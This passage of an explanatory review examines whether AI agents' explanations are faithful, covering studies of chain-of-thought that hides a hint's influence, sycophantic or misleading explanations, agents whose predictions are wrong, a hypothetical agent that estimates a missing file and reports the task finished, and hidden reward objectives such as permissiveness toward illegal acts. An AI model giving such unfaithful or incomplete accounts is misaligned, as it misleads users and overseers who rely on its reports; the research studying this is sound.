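In most of the experiments on approval, the researchers made sure the statements about an agent's plan were accurate. Users of a real agent have no such guarantee, and a false statement can lead them to approve an agent they would otherwise have stopped.

### Four failures

An explanation can mislead in four ways, and each leads to a different mistake about alignment. The table gives an example of each for the delivery robot.

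| Failure | Explanation | Facts | The lawyer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason invented after the fact | "I took the street to protect your packet." | The planner penalised wear on the wheels. | Trusts the robot to keep a packet dry, although it gives packets no weight |
| The designers' intended goal in place of the learned one | "My goal is to reach your office." | In training, the office was always at the end of a street, and the robot learned to go to the end of the street. | Approves the goal, and the packet goes to the wrong building after the office moves |
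| A wrong forecast | "I expect to arrive at 11:50." | The robot's map lacks some roadworks. | Approves a trip that will miss the deadline |
| An omission | "I am taking the street to avoid jolts." | This is true, but the yard would be 15 minutes faster. | Accepts a trade-off without knowing that there was one |

An invented reason is always unfaithful to the agent's decision process, but a faithful explanation can still contain a wrong forecast or leave something out. A test that only checks for faithfulness would therefore miss some of these failures. Designers who report the intended goal may also honestly believe that the system learned it.

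### Rationale generation

One early approach accepted invented reasons in exchange for explanations that anyone could read. *Rationalization* (2017) proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea with *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river.

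Sixty people played the game. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while the player explained the move aloud, and software transcribed the explanation. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network that translates the state of the board and the latest move into a sentence. For a move to the right, for example, it wrote that there were cars to the left and in front. The network learned to write what a person might say about a move, and its training did not reward it for matching an agent's actual decision process.

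In a first study, 128 people rated the generated explanations above randomly chosen human ones but below the best human ones. In a second, 65 people compared two versions of the network, one that used the whole board and one that used only the 7 × 7 grid around the frog. The whole-board version produced more detailed explanations, and 48 people said these made them more confident in the agent's ability, while 15 chose the other version. Yet both versions explained the same moves, so the agent's ability was the same. The moves came from human players, so there was no agent whose reasons the explanations could have matched.

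Ehsan and colleagues had found that a learning agent could play well with a limited view, so the whole-board version could also cite things an agent had never seen. They acknowledge that their explanations do not necessarily reveal how an agent really decides, and suggest adding more technical explanations where people need them.

Other methods, such as belief maps and the route planner built by Sukkerd and colleagues, are designed so that the explanation is tied to the decision. This rules out invented reasons, but the forecasts can still be wrong.

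In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues combined the two approaches. They first trained a decision tree to imitate an agent. The tree reaches each action through a series of simple questions. For each action, they gave a language model the questions and answers that led to it and asked for an explanation in plain words. They tested this on simulated rescue agents in a grid of 20 rooms. Some agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as soon as they found them, some explored every room first, and some ignored rubble and victims and followed a fixed route.

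The table shows how often the language model identified the agent's strategy. Each figure is based on 20 cases. For the first two kinds of agent, the researchers picked moves that were consistent with either strategy.

| Agent's strategy | With the decision tree | With sample moves | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble and rescue victims at once | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
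| Follow a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the tree, the language model inferred from a rescue agent's task that the agent would clear rubble at once, and so substituted the intended goal for the real one. Given sample moves, the model could often predict the next step of an agent on a fixed route, but it never gave the right reason.

Even with the tree, when an agent that explored first was heading for a distant room, the explanation named its specific goal only 25% of the time. The tree is also a copy of the agent, so an explanation that matches the tree can still misdescribe the agent.

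### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

Language models can explain their own decisions, and many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But this reasoning is text that the model generates, not a record of its computations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that this reasoning reflects real introspection, and notes that models may give misleading reasons because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

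Researchers can't easily read a model's true reasons from its network, so they look for inconsistencies in its behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several signs that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. A model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different arguments, or its reasoning may contradict its final answer. It may also change its answer because of a hint and then justify the new answer on other grounds.

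In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with published weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint. Some hints appealed to the user's opinion, and others to sources such as hidden data about the question. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. Earlier work by other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Hints that appealed to sycophancy were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%. This matters for judging alignment because a user who suggests an answer and then reads an argument for it that doesn't mention the suggestion may mistake the model's agreement for independent support.

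Users who see only the final answer are less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Answers may instead omit hints because they are shorter and leave out much of the reasoning, and a keyword count can't rule this out.

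The exact rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence about either. The rates can also vary greatly with the type of hint. In a study of 445 logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

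### Explanations that help predict a model

Other results are more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The score is

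gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20% of the possible improvement.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's explanation of its own answer also helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the models' explanations of their own answers contained some information an outsider would lack.

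However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if it would kill four men by continuing and four women by swerving. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. A user who approved of the stated principle would have approved of a rule the model did not follow.

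A misleading explanation does not necessarily mean that a model is hiding its biases. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant information. The observers in the study were other models, so it doesn't show how much the explanations would help people.

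### Self-reports of trained preferences

A stricter test is to give a model preferences that the researchers know and then ask about them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos according to

score = w₁ × floor area + w₂ × ceiling height + …

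with five features in all. The researchers drew each weight at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth might have liked low ceilings. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights.

The models then made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each feature. They couldn't look back at their choices to work this out, and common sense wouldn't have helped because the weights were random.

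| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. By this measure, GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights at first, and 55% after the extra training. The researchers measured the 55% on characters whose weights had not appeared in that training.

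The training also improved the models' reports about choices for which they had received no special preferences. For these choices, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation that studies have found when people describe their own decision weights is about 0.80.

Reports like these would be very useful for judging alignment, because they put numbers on how much a model values different things. But the models had no incentive to misreport their preferences about condos, and the study covered only simple choices between two options. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models examined their own workings, since learning the preferences might also have taught them to describe those preferences.

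Young's hint experiments tested whether models mention an influence without being asked, while Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report one when asked. Models may therefore be able to explain themselves better than they usually do. A user could learn more by asking "how much did my suggestion affect your answer?" than by reading the model's reasoning, though neither experiment tested that question.

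### Agents that imagine the results of their actions

Some language-model agents predict the result of each action before they choose one. Those predictions could serve as ready-made explanations of expected outcomes if they were accurate. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, November 2026) compared such predictions with what actually happened in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

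At each of 1,590 decisions, an agent chose among four actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. For each action, the agent wrote a note predicting what it would see next. It then rated the actions from 1 to 9 and took the best-rated one. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. Two larger models, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, did so for 25% and 27%.

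In one case, Llama-8B was at a garbage can where it had just seen the CD it needed. The model first gave its highest rating, 7.34, to the best action, picking up the CD. It then predicted that it would find the CD by going to the same garbage can. This prediction raised the rating of that move from 6.82 to 7.47 and made it the first choice, although the move would have done nothing.

To find out what the predictions contributed, Chen and Chen replaced them with other notes, including a placebo, which was neutral text of the same length. The table shows how often the agent chose the best action without notes, and how many percentage points that rate changed with each kind of note.

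| Note on each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text (placebo) | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The agent's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| The true result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The agents' own predictions helped no more than the placebo. When the researchers reversed the true results, so that successes looked like failures and vice versa, accuracy fell by 7.5 to 9.8 points, which shows that the agents did use the notes. A prediction can therefore influence a choice and still be wrong.

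The larger models' warnings were also less reliable when the agent was more likely to make a mistake, which is when a user would need them most. Qwen-27B's prediction correctly reported the impossible action's failure 83.6% of the time when the model already rated that action last, but only 62.3% of the time in other decisions.

However, the predictions helped the agent complete whole tasks. Qwen-27B completed 81.3% of 134 tasks without notes, 90.3% with its own predictions and 88.8% with true results. Yet when it followed a prediction that an object would be in a certain place, the object was there only 32% of the time. Notes that repeated what the agent had seen earlier raised its completion rate to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly remind the agent of what it already knows or believes. An agent's success on tasks is therefore weak evidence that its predictions are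 accurate.

Checking forecasts against another source works better than asking the agent to be careful. Llama-8B chose the best action 5.0 percentage points more often when it used predictions by Qwen-27B. When instead told to check first whether each action was possible, Llama-8B predicted success for only 32% of the impossible actions but also predicted failure for a quarter of the possible ones. The study covered three fairly small models in one simulated environment, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest agents.

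### Obstacles that agents do not mention

An agent may also fail to report an obstacle that blocked its work. Suppose it has to compare this year's sales with last year's, but the file with last year's figures is missing. If it estimates those figures and reports only that the comparison is finished, its stated purpose is correct and the user has no reason to object. Software such as the consent ledger, which builds its statements from recorded events, could reveal the failed attempt to open the file even if the agent did not mention it.

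### Recovering an objective from changes in behaviour

Developers can also look for a model's objectives without asking the model. They often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses, but the scores do not show which qualities earn them. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, developed a method called Obj-Disco that describes these qualities in words. It uses copies of the model that developers saved at different points in training, and builds up a list of objectives in repeated rounds:

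1. Find the prompts for which the current list explains the reward worst.
2. Show another language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. Select the description that most improves the match with the reward.
4. Keep it only if other models can score responses consistently from the description, and if the scores follow a regular trend over training.

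The result is a weighted sum of objectives that approximates the reward. In one case, the researchers used a public reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. Obj-Disco found three objectives:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| More specific and clearer practical advice | 0.35 |
| Longer responses | 0.27 |
| More permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The developers of such a model could sincerely say that its goal is helpfulness. A user who believed them would not expect the model to have become more willing to discuss crimes.

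Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 runs, compared with 20.6% and 0% for two simpler methods. A single run would therefore miss the problem about four times in ten. New models trained on the recovered objectives earned more than 90% of the reward that the original models earned. This result is more reassuring about the main objectives than about rare ones. Permissiveness had the smallest weight of the three, so a list could omit it and still account for most of the reward.

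In the first of two studies that tested Obj-Disco with people, 20 participants saw examples of how responses had changed during training and had to pick the matching objective from four descriptions. Examples chosen by Obj-Disco helped, but participants still picked the wrong objective in most cases. They were right 39.9% of the time with those examples and 25.5% with random ones, when guessing would give 25%.

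In the second study, 16 people saw a response from the original model and chose the most similar of four others.

| Source of the response | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives | 35.6% |
| Model trained on objectives proposed in a single step | 27.1% |
| Model without this training | 20.6% |
| Model trained on objectives from repeated filtering | 16.7% |

This supports the claim that the recovered objectives shape behaviour, although participants chose one of the other responses nearly two thirds of the time. Neither study measured whether people approved of the objectives.

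Ordinary users can't run this check because it requires the reward scores and saved copies of the model. A developer or outside auditor could run it and publish the list alongside the stated goal. The method relies on other language models to propose and score objectives, so it may miss trends that those models fail to detect. Like other behavioural methods, it can't distinguish between goals that produce the same responses.

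### How people respond to convincing but false explanations

These failures would do less harm if people could recognise false explanations. In the study of rescue agents, half of the explanations based on sample moves contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. Participants showed no significant preference between these and the accurate ones, even though they could see what the agent did next. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people either did not notice the inventions or did not mind them.

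In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. More than 200 participants trusted these explanations almost as much as honest explanations of correct answers. The most effective ones resembled expert advice, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Most participants based their trust on the explanation itself rather than on the facts or their view of the AI system. When they repeatedly caught false explanations, their trust gradually fell.

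Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured how often people accepted wrong answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The study had five groups of 25 people. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's other figures.

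| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A different model wrote the arguments after the first model had answered, so the reasons were invented by design. One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against, but each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

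In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning gave just as many correct verdicts as people who saw two-sided arguments. Their sensitivity, calculated as for the misaligned plans, was also about the same (0.6, compared with 0.5 for two-sided arguments and 0.2 for the answer alone). These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw the full reasoning, which is an advantage where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often would with an agent that is about to act. They accepted the same share of answers overall (57%) as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

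The participants judged answers to exam questions, so it is uncertain whether two-sided arguments would also help people judge an agent's goals. For the delivery robot, the argument for its stated purpose might be that it avoids cobbles whenever it carries a packet. The argument against might be that it also avoids them when empty, which would suggest to the lawyer that it is protecting its wheels.
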